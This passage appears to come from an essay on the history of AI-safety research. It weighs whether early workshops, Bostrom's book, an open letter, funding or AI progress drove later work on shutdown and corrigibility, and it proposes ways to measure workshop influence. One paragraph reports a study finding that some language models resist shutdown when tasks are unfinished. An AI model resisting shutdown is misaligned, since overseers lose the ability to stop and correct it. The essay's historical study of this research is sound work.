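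Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surely reached far more people than the workshops did. Ahmed and colleagues begin their article with an imagined student who reads the book, finds the web forums and goes to work at a technology company. No conference paper appears in that story. But when Bostrom wrote about machines that learn values, he drew on the paper Dewey had given at the 2011 AGI conference, so some of the circle's papers may have had their main effect through the book.

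The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter probably did more than the workshops to make the subject respectable among AI researchers. Academics can discuss a subject without embarrassment when well-known professors have signed a letter about it, but a workshop paper by a little-known author doesn't have that effect. The letter cannot explain which technical problems researchers later chose, since MIRI's definitions and Armstrong's methods did not come from it.

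Funding increased the number of people doing the research, and it grew much larger after the grants that had shaped the Phoenix workshop. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. But funders were also responding to the arguments. Early conversations with MIRI contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision to look into AI risk, so MIRI helped create a source of money that later supported many other groups.

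Progress in AI is the best explanation for the recent papers on shutdown. In 2015 no machine understood that it had an off switch. In 2026 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published a paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a refereed journal, on how unfinished tasks cause some leading language models to resist shutdown. Researchers would have had to study such behaviour even without the Austin workshop. Without "Corrigibility", they might have used other words for it and might not have begun with five ready-made conditions. The workshop may not have contributed to this, since the paper was already online.

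The 28 abstracts that AGI-Impacts rejected could help separate the effect of the venues from other influences. If the committee narrowly turned down some that were as good as those it accepted, comparing the later careers of the two groups of authors would show whether a place on the programme had mattered. This would be possible only if FHI's committee had kept the reviewers' scores.

Year-by-year citation counts would help show whether the AAAI risk papers were cited for their subject or because of the workshop. The nine Austin papers on robots, jobs and teaching had the same venue and publisher as the five on AI risk. If citations of the risk papers rose sharply after 2015, or again when language models became capable, while citations of the other nine stayed flat, the subject was probably the cause. The risk papers could also be compared with MIRI's technical reports from the same period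 that never went to a workshop, although MIRI may have sent its most promising papers to AAAI.

The simplest method would be to ask authors such as Nayebi, Thornley and the Berkeley group how they first came across the shutdown problem, which they presumably remember roughly. If most of them heard a talk or browsed an AAAI volume, the workshops deserve more credit than the present evidence gives them. If most instead read *Superintelligence* or followed a link from LessWrong, the workshops mainly provided a paper to cite.
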